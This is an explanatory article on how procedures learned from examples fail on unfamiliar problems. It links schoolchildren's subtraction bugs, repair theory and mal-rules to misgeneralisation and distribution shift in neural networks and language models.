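# How learned procedures fail on unfamiliar problems: kinds of error and their causes in trained models

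## What a learned procedure is and what it means for one to misgeneralise

A procedure is a sequence of steps that turns a problem into an answer, such as long division or column subtraction. A procedure learned from examples misgeneralises when the learner applies it to a new kind of problem and gets wrong answers, even if it works on every familiar problem.

Education researchers have collected such errors in schoolchildren's arithmetic since at least the 1920s, and machine-learning researchers now find them in neural networks, including the large language models behind chatbots. Both pupils and networks may learn these procedures by generalising from examples. Networks do so in training, and VanLehn (1985), in *Arithmetic Procedures are Induced from Examples*, argued that pupils mainly do so too, with the teacher's explanations mostly steering which features of the examples they generalise.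 VanLehn granted that this fails as a moment-by-moment account of a classroom, because pupils sometimes grasp a point without an example. A pupil can show the working on paper, but a network's steps may be internal calculations that nobody can read directly.

### How a model learns from examples

A neural network consists of simple processing units in layers. Each connection between units has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit influences the next. During training, a program shows the network an example, compares the output with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, then repeats this over a very large collection of examples. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with ordinary software, for which programmers write the instructions by hand. The network's procedure is instead stored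 in the weights that training produces, so researchers have to infer it from the outputs or from close study of the network's insides.

A model's training distribution is the range of problems in its training and how often each kind appears. Problems outside that range, or very rare in it, are out-of-distribution.

A language model is a network that predicts text. Software cuts the text into tokens, which may be words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. A long number may become one token or several, and *AI-rithmetic* (2026), a study of addition in language models, tentatively links some errors to tokens that hold more than one digit. The model takes the tokens so far and predicts the next one. It writes an answer by adding each prediction to the text and predicting again. In pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, the model learns to predict the next token on an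 enormous body of text.

Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, call the transformer the standard architecture for large language models. Its central operation is attention, which lets the model draw on other tokens while it works on the current one. For each token the network computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. It compares the current token's query with the key of every token in view, turns the scores into weights that add up to one, and takes the weighted sum of the values. A lecture in the University of Washington's *Large Language Models* slides gives the formula, here in slightly tidied notation:

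$$\text{output}_i=\sum_j \text{softmax}_j\left(\frac{q_i\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)v_j$$

Softmax turns scores into weights, and $d$ is the length of the query and key lists. Lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2024) show a model processing the word "it" and putting a heavy weight on "animal", the word that "it" refers to. A model has to learn in training to put weight on the token that matters, because the formula does not guarantee it, and it can learn this only for the kinds of text in its training data.

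Fine-tuning is a later stage that trains an existing model further on a narrower set of examples, such as radiological images. In reinforcement learning, another later stage, the training program rewards some outputs and penalises others, and the weights change to make rewarded outputs more likely. The training program can often check answers to mathematics and programming problems automatically. If it checks only the final answer, every procedure that reaches that answer gets the same reward, even if its steps would fail on another problem.

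A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out intermediate steps before it answers. This gives it more computation per problem and lets it break a hard task into smaller ones. Bengio and colleagues compare models with and without reasoning on a riddle about something dark that lives up high until it is ground and sits dry until it is drowned. The model without reasoning answers "sugar cube", while the reasoning model considers a pencil, coffee beans and a candle, and favours coffee beans. People can inspect its written steps as a procedure, though calculations inside the network still produce each step.

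### A definition

Let $f$ be the correct rule, which assigns every problem its right answer. Let $r$ be the rule the learner has actually acquired, and $X$ the set of problems it trained on. The learner misgeneralises when

$$r(x)=f(x)\ \text{for every } x \text{ in } X,\qquad r(x)\neq f(x)\ \text{for some } x \text{ outside } X.$$

Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) work in this setting in *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* and conclude that $r$ and $f$ cannot be distinguished using the training data. More examples from $X$ do not help, since both rules fit all of them. They call $r$ a shortcut when it is also simpler than $f$.

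With real learners, agreement on $X$ is rarely perfect, so "every" has to mean "nearly every". The definition also depends only on answers, so if two people subtract by different methods but get the same result on every possible problem, neither misgeneralises. It also excludes a learner who does badly on $X$ itself, because that learner has not learned the task yet.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses two related terms that differ in meaning from the misgeneralisation of a procedure. An "out-of-distribution failure" is any failure on inputs or tasks that training did not include, so it also covers cases where the model had no relevant procedure. "Goal misgeneralisation" occurs when a system learns a goal that fits the training data and carries it over wrongly to new data. A procedure can be wrong even when the goal is right, as when a pupil wants the right answer to a subtraction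 problem but uses a faulty method.

### A pupil who never borrows

Ben-Zeev, writing on erroneous mathematical thinking, gives the example of a pupil who answers 63 − 29 with 46 rather than the correct 34. Because 9 is larger than 3, the standard method is to borrow one from the 6 and turn the 3 into 13, which gives 13 − 9 = 4 in the units column and 5 − 2 = 3 in the tens. The pupil instead subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in every column, which gives 9 − 3 = 6 and 6 − 2 = 4.

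The same pupil correctly answers 43 for 68 − 25. In each column, the pupil computes the size of the difference, $|t-b|$, where $t$ is the top digit and $b$ is the bottom digit. This equals $t-b$ whenever $t$ is at least as large as $b$, so the pupil's rule and the correct one agree on all of $X$ if $X$ contains only problems without borrowing.

In *Rules and Principles in Cognitive Diagnosis*, Langley, Wogulis and Ohlsson (1989) list the eleven most frequent faulty subtraction methods, of which smaller-from-larger is the most common, with 124 cases compared with 67 for the second. They also observe that nearly all subtraction errors occur on borrowing problems.

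A test of any length catches the fault only if it contains a problem on which the two rules differ, and the person who sets it has to suspect the difference first. The smaller digit is on top in 45 of the 100 possible pairs of units digits, so a mixed test of ten two-digit problems with random units digits would miss the fault only about once in 400 times. A worksheet from the week before the class learns borrowing would miss it every time, even with a thousand problems.

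### Bugs, slips and missing knowledge

One answer of 46 proves little, because the pupil might have misread a digit. Brown and VanLehn (1980) give a strict criterion for calling an error systematic in *Repair Theory*. They call a precisely defined faulty variant of a procedure a bug. Diagnosing a pupil with a particular bug means predicting which problems on a test the pupil will get wrong and the digits of the wrong answers. They accept the diagnosis only if the bug generates all the pupil's answers on the test.

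The table below applies the criterion to three entries from their catalogue. The first pupil subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, whichever is on top. The second borrows by adding ten to the top digit but forgets to take one from the next column. The third writes 0 wherever the top digit is smaller than the bottom one.

| Problem | Correct answer | Smaller from larger | Borrows without taking one away | Writes zero instead of borrowing |
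|---|---|---|---|---|
| 68 − 25 | 43 | 43 | 43 | 43 |
| 63 − 29 | 34 | 46 | 44 | 40 |
| 81 − 38 | 43 | 57 | 53 | 50 |
| 52 − 17 | 35 | 45 | 45 | 40 |

All the rules give the same answer in the first row and different answers in the second and third. In the last row, two different bugs both produce 45, because 7 − 2 and 12 − 7 are equal. A teacher who saw only that answer could not tell whether to explain when to borrow or how to finish borrowing. Such coincidences are unlikely over a whole test, which is why Brown and VanLehn think there is little chance that a bug diagnosed from a whole test is random error.

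A slip is an unintended, unsystematic error in carrying out an otherwise correct procedure. In VanLehn's example, someone who knows how to subtract writes 7 − 2 = 4. Nothing about the problem predicts whether a slip will occur or which digit it will produce. A pupil with a bug may also make slips, which makes the bug harder to diagnose because the pupil's answers no longer match the faulty procedure's digit for digit.

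The whole-test criterion can miss systematic errors. VanLehn reports that bugs are unstable: they appear and vanish over short periods, sometimes in the middle of a testing session, and one bug may replace another. A pupil who switches between two faulty methods fails the criterion for both and can look merely careless. So a diagnosis that meets the criterion is strong evidence of a systematic error, but failure to find one is weaker evidence that the errors are slips.

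Lack of knowledge is a separate case. A pupil who has not been taught borrowing has no step for 63 − 29 and may leave it blank. VanLehn calls this "testing beyond training" and distinguishes it from cases where the pupil has a step for the problem but the step contains wrong information. One such pupil borrows correctly when the top digit is smaller than the bottom one, but also borrows when the two are equal. That pupil's procedure has all its steps, but the condition for borrowing is too broad. In practice the distinction is not always clear, because a pupil who gets stuck at a missing step often improvises a way past it, and the improvisation can become a bug. This is the central idea of repair theory.

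These distinctions also apply to machines. *MalruleLib* (2026) extends the approach to other areas of mathematics, writing pupils' misconceptions as runnable programs and using them to evaluate language models. *AI-rithmetic* finds that when models add, they make both systematic errors, in which one number is misaligned with the other, and carrying errors that look much like independent slips.

### What a good score leaves open

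Trained models usually face a test on problems from the same source as their training examples. There is good mathematics behind the practice. Yang and colleagues set out a standard result for a learner that picks the shortest rule consistent with $n$ random training examples. If the correct rule takes $|f|$ bits to describe, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\text{error on the same distribution}\ \leq\ \frac{|f|\ln 2+\ln(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

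For a rule of 1,000 bits, 100,000 examples and 99% confidence, the bound is about 0.7%. This is a strong guarantee, but it covers only new problems from the same distribution. Two rules can both satisfy it and disagree on every problem outside that distribution. If a pupil's worksheets never require borrowing, for example, the guarantee applies both to correct subtraction and to the faulty rule of taking the smaller digit from the larger in each column.

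Something close to this happens in practice. *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026) compares six training runs of one speech-recognition model on 460 hours of speech, each with a different random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training). On new recordings of the familiar kind, the six error rates were within 0.04 percentage points of each other. On recordings from a different collection, they spread over 8.57 points, and a run's error rate on familiar recordings did not predict its error rate on these. A larger model showed the same pattern over three runs, with spreads of 0.06 and 2.66 points. We cannot tell from error rates what procedure each run learned, but models that performed almost identically on $X$ clearly performed differently outside it.

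A correct answer to one wording of a word problem is weak evidence that a model has learned a sound procedure, because such a procedure should not depend on the wording. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) compares models' answers to equivalent wordings of the same questions. A model sometimes answered a question correctly on a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions, but failed most of its other wordings. Among 164 pairs of models whose accuracies were within three points of each other, the more accurate model answered a smaller share of questions reliably in 40 pairs.

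Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025) argue in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* that people can trust exams because human misunderstandings are few and structured. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of five, eight and five syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, and an examiner can plan for that. They define a keystone set as a minimal set of questions that nobody with a human misunderstanding could answer entirely correctly. If pupils only ever used the four rules in the table above, the single problem 63 − 29 would be a keystone set, because only the correct rule gives 34. For a language model, the inference from a right answer to the correct rule holds only if the model's possible misunderstandings are the same as people's. A model that had memorised this one problem would also answer 34 without having the correct rule.

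Mancoridis and colleagues tested whether models that can define a concept can also use it. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology, and then to use those concepts. The definitions were correct 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, the models still misjudged whether it applied to an example a little over a quarter of the time (guessing would be wrong half the time), and they failed 40% of the tasks that asked them to produce an example. DeepSeek-R1, the reasoning model in the group, failed at about the same rate when producing examples.

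These models date from 2024 and early 2025, so we should not assume that the rates apply to current systems. The argument also assumes that a person who can define a concept can use it, which is safer for haiku than for Pareto optimality, an economics term that many students can define and still misapply. But the logical point does not depend on the rates. An examiner can choose a few revealing subtraction problems for pupils because researchers have catalogued the wrong rules pupils use, but an examiner testing a model first has to find out which wrong rules are possible.

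## How schoolchildren's arithmetic procedures go wrong

Much of what researchers know about pupils' wrong arithmetic rules comes from a group building tutoring software in the 1970s. Brown, Burton and colleagues (1977), in *Aspects of a Theory for Automated Student Modelling*, describe a pupil whose teacher believed for much of a school year that the pupil's addition errors were random. On a word problem that required adding 2975 and 1828, the pupil wrote 3191 instead of 4803. Whenever a column came to ten or more, the pupil wrote down the carry digit and dropped the units digit. From right to left, the columns added up to 13, 9, 17 and 3, and the pupil wrote 1, 9, 1 and 3.

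The pupil made the same mistake in multiplication, where 8 × 6 = 48 became 4. The teacher saw only the final answer to the word problem and concluded that the pupil had trouble with word problems too. Brown and colleagues concluded from cases like this that pupils follow procedures well, but that the procedures are often wrong.

### Errors as edits to a correct procedure

Brown and colleagues represented a skill as a procedural network, a program made up of smaller procedures that call one another. Subtraction, for example, calls procedures for lining up the numbers, borrowing and finding the difference in a column. They stored an average of two or three faulty versions of each small procedure alongside the correct one. The program can swap in a faulty version, work through a test and compare the results with a pupil's answers. If they match, the pupil's error amounts to a small edit to a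 correct procedure. Skills can share a small procedure, so one edit can explain errors in both addition and multiplication.

The program can also try combinations of edits, since many pupils have two or more bugs at once. But it can find only faults that someone has already written into the network, so the researchers had to study the unexplained answers by hand to extend the catalogue.

In *Diagnostic Models for Procedural Bugs in Basic Mathematical Skills*, Brown and Burton (1978) reported using this approach to diagnose 1,300 pupils from 20,000 test items. Burton later wrote DEBUGGY, a program that automated the analysis for thousands more. By 1985 VanLehn could cite 76 bugs in subtraction, 68 in adding fractions and 57 in adding and subtracting signed numbers.

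The group also made BUGGY, a game in which the computer plays a pupil with a hidden bug and teachers try to identify the bug. One team saw the answer 13 for 17 + 5 and tried two similar sums, 18 + 6 and 43 + 79. They decided that the pupil was adding the two digits of each column's total, so that 7 + 5 = 12 became 1 + 2 = 3. On 21 + 39 their rule gives 51, but the computer answered 15. The team then tried a wider range of problems, including 51 + 1707, which the computer answered with 21. Adding up every digit in the problem gives all of these answers. On 18 + 6 and 43 + 79 it gives the same answers as the team's first rule, so the team could not have found their mistake from those two sums.

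### Repair theory step by step

To explain why pupils have these bugs and not others, Brown and VanLehn trace most of them to what pupils improvise when they reach a missing step. They call the point where the pupil gets stuck an impasse, and the small change that gets the pupil past it a repair.

Their model starts from correct subtraction, written as rules that pair a condition with an action. For a single column, the rules are roughly these:

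- If there is no bottom digit, copy the top digit into the answer.
- If the top digit is smaller than the bottom digit, borrow and then take the difference.
- Otherwise, take the difference.

To borrow in subtraction, a pupil takes one from the top digit of the next column to the left and adds ten to the top digit of the current column. If the next top digit is zero, the pupil changes it to nine and borrows from the column beyond. A pupil can subtract the digits in a column only if the bottom digit is no larger than the top one, and can take one away only from a digit above zero.

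The model then deletes a rule. Brown and VanLehn use deletion as a compact way to list the incomplete procedures pupils might have, including those of pupils who have not reached the relevant lesson. They do not claim that every pupil with a bug once knew the whole procedure and forgot part of it.

Suppose that the borrowing rule is missing and the problem is 538 − 264, which equals 274. The units column gives 4 as usual. In the tens column 3 is smaller than 6, but no rule now tells the pupil to borrow, so the general rule applies and the pupil tries to take the difference. That action needs a bottom digit no larger than the top one, so the pupil is stuck. Brown and VanLehn describe four repairs:

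| Repair | What the pupil does in the tens column | What ends up on the page |
|---|---|---|
| Skip | Writes nothing and moves on | 3, a gap, 4 |
| Quit | Gives up on the problem | only the 4 in the units column |
| Swap digits | Works out 6 − 3 | 334 |
| Fall back on counting | Reasons that taking six things from three leaves none | 304 |

A pupil who swaps the digits in a column shows the smaller-from-larger bug, and one who falls back on counting writes zero instead of borrowing. These repairs are ordinary ways of getting unstuck, like leaving out a step or trying it somewhere else. Brown and VanLehn wanted the repairs to be ordinary because pupils could plausibly bring such tactics to subtraction from other activities.

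Some repairs produce work that looks wrong even to a pupil who does not know the right answer. After seeing many worked problems, a pupil may notice that no answer has a gap in the middle or two digits in one column. Brown and VanLehn call a check for such a flaw a critic. In their model, a repair that violates a critic never becomes a bug, so the critic against gaps rules out the skip repair in the table.

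Yet some pupils do leave the column blank. Brown and VanLehn kept the critic that rejects gaps in answers because without it their model would also generate a pupil who takes one from the next column, forgets to add ten and then leaves a blank, which experienced diagnosticians thought no child would ever do. A pupil who has not yet learned to borrow may not have noticed that answers have no gaps, while a pupil who can borrow almost certainly has. That would explain the difference, but the theory did not account for when pupils acquire each critic.

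A different rule is missing when a pupil can borrow from nonzero digits but has not learned to borrow from zero. This pupil gets stuck on 305 − 109, which equals 196. In the units column, 5 is smaller than 9, so the pupil tries to borrow from the tens digit, but that digit is 0.

One repair is to skip subtracting one but still add ten to the 5. The columns then give 15 − 9 = 6, 0 − 0 = 0 and 3 − 1 = 2, so the answer is 206. Another is to take the one from the next digit along, which turns the 3 into a 2 and gives 106. A third pupil might abandon borrowing, return to the units column and get stuck again because 5 is smaller than 9. Subtracting the 5 from the 9 instead gives 204. All three pupils lack the same piece of knowledge, although their answers suggest three different misunderstandings.

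The last case takes two repairs because, in the theory, a pupil repairing an impasse looks only at the present difficulty, not at what will follow. A few bugs need no repair. If a pupil lacks only the rule for taking one from the next column, every remaining step still works, so the pupil borrows without reducing that column and never notices a problem.

### What the theory generates and what it misses

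The theory generated 33 procedures from one version of correct subtraction. Of these, 21 were bugs that the researchers had seen in pupils' work, one was a correct procedure, and one was absurd. The researchers had not yet seen the remaining ten. The number of confirmed bugs had risen from 16 in September 1979 to 21 that December as the researchers studied more pupils, so the theory had predicted some bugs before the researchers saw them.

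However, the catalogue then held 89 bugs, counted more generously than VanLehn's 76, so the theory missed more than three quarters of them. It did better on common bugs. It accounts for smaller-from-larger, which has 115 cases in VanLehn's later counts, and for the bugs that give 206 and 106 on 305 − 109, which have 64 and 41. But it fails on another common bug, with 43 cases, in which pupils borrow normally unless the top digit is zero, in which case they just write the bottom digit. A repair could produce this bug from a missing borrowing rule only by rebuilding the whole borrowing procedure for all nonzero top digits.

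Brown and VanLehn found nine conditions, such as "the top digit is zero" or "the two digits are equal", that roughly doubled the number of bugs their theory generated if each could interrupt the procedure and trigger a repair. They left these conditions out because they had chosen them to fit the data, and a theory that can be extended in this way to fit any bug predicts little about which bugs pupils will have.

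Brown and VanLehn also used a general principle to rule out absurd bugs. If rules could be deleted freely, one result would be a pupil who turns zeros into nines when borrowing but never reduces a nonzero digit by one, and who answers 3075 − 1298 with 2787 instead of 1777. They excluded this bug with the principle that a pupil cannot lack an ordinary rule and still have the special case that builds on it. One absurd procedure remained, in which the pupil borrows perfectly, even from zero, but works only on the units column. They could have excluded it only by adding an exception specifically for it.

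The label "absurd" rests on expert opinion, which may be wrong. VanLehn's later list of observed bugs includes one from a pupil who did only the units column. This does not quite match the absurd procedure, since such a pupil might be unable to borrow from zero, but it is a reason to be cautious about claiming that children would never follow a particular procedure.

### Where incomplete procedures come from

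Repair theory takes the incomplete procedures as given. VanLehn (1983), in *Felicity Conditions for Human Skill Acquisition*, tried to derive them from the lessons that pupils receive. A typical American course introduced new subtraction material in about ten lessons over roughly three years. The textbooks contained mostly worked examples and exercises, with little explanation. VanLehn's computer model took a sequence of lessons as input and built a procedure by generalising from the examples in each.

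Worked examples often fit more than one rule. Textbooks introduced borrowing with two-column problems, where the column next to the units is also the leftmost. A pupil who learns to take one from the leftmost column will get every problem in that lesson right. On 365 − 109, the same pupil takes one from the 3 instead of the 6 and answers 166 rather than 256. Six of the 375 pupils with bugs did this. A teacher describing the method would be unlikely to mention the leftmost column, so VanLehn reads the bug as a sign that pupils had learned from how the examples looked.

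Gaps in the examples can also explain why some pupils borrow when the two digits are equal. Columns with equal digits were rare in the textbooks and never had a lesson of their own, so the examples left open whether to borrow only when the top digit is smaller or also when the digits are equal. A pupil who borrows in both cases turns the units column of 75 − 25 into 15 − 5 and writes 10 there. Other pupils learn a condition that is too narrow. They have seen borrowing start only in the units column, so they do not borrow anywhere else.

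Other bugs appear when pupils are tested on problems their lessons haven't covered yet. The pupils who answered 206 or 106 to 305 − 109 may have learned everything taught so far and then met a problem from a later lesson. Always borrowing from the leftmost column has a similar cause, since pupils would learn from a lesson with three-column problems that the rule is wrong. VanLehn suggested that schools could prevent many bugs by adding the missing examples, moving related lessons closer together and not testing pupils between them. But VanLehn called these predictions "suspiciously crisp" and expected surprises if anyone tested them.

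The bug frequencies weaken the case for induction somewhat. VanLehn counted only two cases of borrowing when the digits are equal, compared with 64 of the bug that gives 206. VanLehn acknowledges that the bugs that come from unfinished teaching would appear under any theory in which pupils learn the early lessons correctly. The evidence specific to induction comes from bugs that few pupils have.

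VanLehn's argument against the main alternative, that pupils learn from what the teacher tells them, also has a weakness. A teacher introducing borrowing would probably say to take one from the tens column. A pupil who learned from those words would keep doing so even when the borrowing starts in the hundreds, and nobody had seen a pupil do this. But two-column examples fit "the tens column" just as well as "the leftmost column", so a pupil who generalises from examples might make the same error. VanLehn recognised this and concluded that the theory has to explain why pupils consider some rules that fit their examples and not others.

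Part of VanLehn's explanation is that pupils assume that the examples are correct, that the teacher shows all the working and that each lesson adds at most one new branch to the procedure. Without this limit on branches, a learner could never settle on a rule from a limited set of examples, because there could always be an exception that the examples had not shown. To test whether lesson boundaries guide learning, VanLehn proposed shuffling the examples and dividing them into lessons at arbitrary points. If the boundaries do guide learning, pupils should acquire different bugs. VanLehn was confident of the result but had not run the experiment.

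VanLehn compared the model's predictions with the work of 1,147 pupils, who had 76 different bugs among them. The model predicted 49 bugs. Pupils had 25 of these, another 17 were plausible, and seven were so strange that VanLehn counted them against the theory. The original repair theory, counted the same way, had generated 12 observed bugs. The new model still missed 51, but VanLehn thought other kinds of learning might have produced some of these, which makes them less damaging to the theory than the seven strange predictions.

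VanLehn also estimated how many bugs the best possible theory of induction might explain. Of the 78 subtraction bugs known by then, 66 could be described using features visible in an example, such as a zero on top or a blank underneath. This 85% is a rough upper limit, because a bug that can be described this way was not necessarily learned from examples. VanLehn had an explanation for only five of the other 12 bugs.

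One of the five seems to come from working with coins. To subtract 19 from 85, a pupil starts with eight dimes and five pennies but needs nine pennies. The pupil trades four dimes to the bank for four pennies, as if the coins were worth the same. That leaves four dimes and nine pennies, and taking away 19 gives 30 instead of 66. Only one pupil in the sample did this.

### Steps without their purpose

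In VanLehn's account, pupils know what to do at each step but not what the step is for. VanLehn compares them to a novice cook who follows a gravy recipe knowing only which ingredients to add and in what order. Expert cooks know that the flour is there to thicken the sauce, so they can use cornstarch if they run out. They can also work out what went wrong if the gravy is lumpy.

In subtraction, the purpose of borrowing is to exchange one unit of a column for ten of the column to its right. A pupil who understood this and got stuck at the zero in 305 − 109 could exchange a hundred for ten tens and then exchange one of those tens for ten units. Many pupils instead skip the step or do it in a different column. VanLehn takes this as evidence that they never learned the purpose of borrowing or cannot apply that knowledge when they need it.

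Adults may not be much better. VanLehn gave five of them nine tasks that required a change to the usual method, such as adding from left to right. One could do none, and the others could do some but not all. With so few people, the result shows little more than that a person may only partly understand a familiar procedure.

Many teachers use coins or blocks to convey the purpose of the written procedure. VanLehn cites interviews in which Resnick found pupils who could calculate with such objects and knew which objects stood for which digits, but did not connect that method with the written one. They made the connection easily when they matched each step with the objects to a step on paper. So some pupils had knowledge that could have prevented a bad repair, but in a form that did not help with written problems.

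### Bugs that come and go

A pupil with a missing rule may choose different repairs on different occasions, skipping the step on one problem and moving it to another column on the next. The answers then seem to come from two bugs, one replacing the other, although the same rule is missing throughout. VanLehn's later papers call this bug migration. Brown and VanLehn had used that name only for a change between two tests a few days apart, and called switching within a test "tinkering".

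In *Towards a Theory of Impasse-driven Learning*, VanLehn (1987) revises the explanation of borrowing from the left. A pupil who has seen only two-column examples remembers that the column to borrow from is both next to the current one and leftmost. In 365 − 109 no column is both, so the pupil is stuck. If the pupil ignores "next to", the answer is 166. If the pupil ignores "leftmost", the answer is 256, which is correct. If the pupil skips the step of taking one from another column, the answer is 266. The pupil in VanLehn's example used all three repairs in one test, initially skipping the step on three problems, then borrowing correctly on two, and later taking one from the leftmost column on seven.

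Under the theory, bugs that replace each other must be repairs to the same impasse. Without this requirement, an explanation that lets pupils change their method from problem to problem could fit almost any set of errors. For example, a pupil may alternate between 206 and 106 on 305 − 109, because both answers come from being unable to take one from zero. Neither bug should alternate with one in which the pupil changes the zero to a nine but doesn't take one from the 3, because that pupil lacks a different rule and never reaches an impasse.

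Brown and VanLehn predicted which bugs would replace each other before the systematic study in 1982, and that study found such patterns. But in 1980 they had already mentioned anecdotal evidence of bug migration, including pupils who had moved between these two bugs, and recalled their shock at the first data. VanLehn therefore slightly overstates the case when he calls bug migration a striking success because the theory predicted it before anyone had found evidence of it.

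Some bugs are stable and do not migrate. In one study that VanLehn cites, 49% of third-graders, 27% of fourth-graders and 13% of fifth-graders had a stable subtraction bug, and some pupils had the same bug six months later. The share of pupils with no bug rose from 19% to 39% to 60% over the same grades. The remaining 32%, 34% and 27% made errors that no stable bug explained. The size of this last group changed little, even as stable bugs became much rarer. Migration may account for some of these pupils' errors, but nobody knows how many.

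Stable bugs are hard to explain with repair theory, because a pupil who improvises afresh at each impasse has no reason to choose the same repair every time. Brown and VanLehn had suggested that some pupils remember a repair and use it again. VanLehn later proposed that pupils learn from their own repairs as they do from a teacher's examples. A pupil who once got past an impasse by taking one from the leftmost column may generalise from that and acquire a wrong rule, or mal-rule, which the pupil then applies like any correct rule, without reaching an impasse.

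VanLehn speculated that a test that asks pupils to do something they have not yet learned can help to create a lasting bug, because they have to improvise and nobody corrects them. In class, a pupil who gets stuck can ask for help and learn the correct step at that point in the procedure. VanLehn had not yet built this idea into a working model or tested it against pupils' work.

### Rules that pupils carry too far

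Repair theory explains errors that begin when a pupil gets stuck. But pupils also make systematic errors without getting stuck, by applying a familiar rule to a problem it does not suit. For instance, teachers tell pupils not to write a zero at the front of an answer, and some pupils stop writing zeros anywhere, so they answer 339 − 237 with 12 instead of 102.

The common bug of writing the bottom digit when the top digit is zero may also come from a familiar rule. Young and O'Shea, who built an earlier model of subtraction errors, suggested that pupils remember from addition that zero plus a number gives that number, and apply the same rule to subtraction. VanLehn found this plausible but incomplete, because it does not explain why pupils apply the rules about zero to subtraction but not the other facts of addition.

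Fractions and decimals offer many more opportunities for such errors, because pupils come to them after years of working with whole numbers. Researchers call the tendency to carry over the old rules whole-number bias. A pupil may add the tops and bottoms of two fractions separately and get 1/2 + 1/3 = 2/5, which is less than the 1/2 the pupil started with. With decimals, a pupil may think that 0.25 is larger than 0.5 because 25 is larger than 5. Comparing the digits this way works when the two decimals have the same number of digits after the point, as with 0.47 and 0.35. An exercise with only such pairs would not reveal the misunderstanding, and would give the pupil more practice in using the wrong rule.

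In algebra, a pupil may move a number across the equals sign without changing its sign, so that 3x + 4 = 19 becomes 3x = 23 instead of 3x = 15. Another may write (a + b)² as a² + b², perhaps because 2(a + b) equals 2a + 2b. Derek Sleeman, who recorded several dozen errors in simple equations, coined the term mal-rule for faulty rules like these. He meant it to describe what pupils write, without any claim about how they think. VanLehn makes a stronger claim by using the term for rules in the pupil's mind.

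The stronger claim requires pupils to use the same mal-rule repeatedly, and in algebra the evidence for this is poor. *Algebra Mal-Rules and Cognitive Accounts of Error* (Payne and Squibb, 1990) found that most mal-rules accounted for very few of the errors in pupils' work. With a long enough list of mal-rules, a researcher can match almost any single wrong answer, but a match does not show that the pupil was following that rule. The whole-test criterion for subtraction bugs guards against such matches but leaves many pupils without a diagnosis.

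Later software depends less on lists of bugs that researchers write by hand. The system in *Automatic Diagnosis of Students' Misconceptions in K-8 Mathematics* inferred faulty procedures from the answers of about 300 pupils by working out how the pupils had wrongly combined basic skills. It can propose a bug that nobody has catalogued, although a procedure that reproduces a pupil's answers may not be the one the pupil used.

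## Classifying unfamiliar problems and the failures they cause

Some of the pupils' bugs showed up because their tests included problems their lessons hadn't covered. Machine-learning researchers study a similar gap, called distribution shift, between the problems a model was trained on and the problems it is later used on. Most of their theory concerns how often a model will go wrong after a shift, but someone diagnosing a bug also needs to know what the wrong answers will be.

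### Kinds of shift

Let $x$ be a problem and $y$ its answer. The probability of meeting the two together splits into two factors:

$$P(x,y)=P(x)\,P(y\mid x).$$

The factor $P(x)$ is how often each problem comes up, and $P(y\mid x)$ is the rule linking problems to answers. The rule is a probability because in many tasks, such as medical diagnosis, the same input can have different answers. Below, $P$ is the training distribution and $Q$ is the distribution in use. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, sorts shifts from $P$ to $Q$ by what changes and what stays the same.

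In covariate shift, the mix of problems changes but the rule for solving them stays the same. For example, a model trains on sums of two-digit numbers and is then given sums of five-digit numbers.

In label shift, the proportions of the answers change, but problems that share an answer look the same as before. For example, half of all arrangements of the sliding puzzle with 15 numbered tiles are impossible to solve. Suppose a model learns to classify arrangements as solvable or unsolvable from equal numbers of each, and a shop then uses it on puzzles of which 99% are solvable. If the model answers "unsolvable" whenever the evidence is balanced, it will be wrong more often than in training.

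In concept shift, the rule that determines the right answer changes. For example, 9 + 5 is 14 in ordinary arithmetic but 2 on a twelve-hour clock. If the model is given only "9 + 5", the input $x$ stays the same while the right answer changes. If the question also mentions a clock, $x$ is different too, and the change could equally count as covariate shift. Whether a concept has shifted therefore depends partly on what we include in $x$.

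Researchers do not all use these names the same way. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) uses "concept shift" for new categories appearing, as when a program that tells dogs from cats has to classify a fox. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) uses "label shift" for a change in $P(y\mid x)$, which is concept shift in Zhao's terms.

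### Rare problems and absent ones

The support of a distribution is the set of problems with probability above zero. A problem can be out-of-distribution because it is outside the support of the training distribution, or because it is inside the support but very rare.

Suppose one training problem in a thousand needs borrowing. A random set of 10,000 examples will contain about ten, and the chance that it contains none is $0.999^{10{,}000}$, or about 1 in 22,000. Ten may be too few to learn from, but a larger set would contain more. If borrowing problems instead have probability zero, a training set of any size will contain none.

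Researchers can also give rare problems more weight. The error in use equals a weighted average over the training distribution:

$$\text{error under } Q=\sum_x P(x)\,\frac{Q(x)}{P(x)}\,\text{loss}(x).$$

If borrowing problems make up 1% of training and 50% of use, each borrowing example in training gets a weight of 50. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) mentions work on covariate shift that relies on this kind of weighting. Outside the support of the training distribution, $P(x)$ is zero, so the ratio is undefined and there are no training examples to weight.

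Zhao gives a short proof that no learner is guaranteed to be right on problems outside the support of its training data. Let $A$ be a set of problems that occur in use but never in training, such as all subtractions with borrowing. The proof compares two worlds that differ only in the right answers on $A$, which follow ordinary subtraction in one world and the smaller-from-larger rule in the other. The learner receives the same training in both worlds, so it acquires the same procedure, which must be wrong on $A in at least one of them. Models sometimes succeed outside the support, but only because something other than the examples, such as a preference for simple rules, favours the right procedure.

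Voigt, Habeck and Giesen (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, measured the two cases separately. They listed about seven million small programs, each a formula in one variable with at most six operations, such as multiplication or a square root. A model was given 1,000 input-output pairs from a hidden program and had to write a program that matched all of them. They placed every program on two maps, one based on the structure of the formula and the other on the shape of its graph. They trained models on programs from the central 80% of a map and tested them on new programs from the same region and from the outer 20%.

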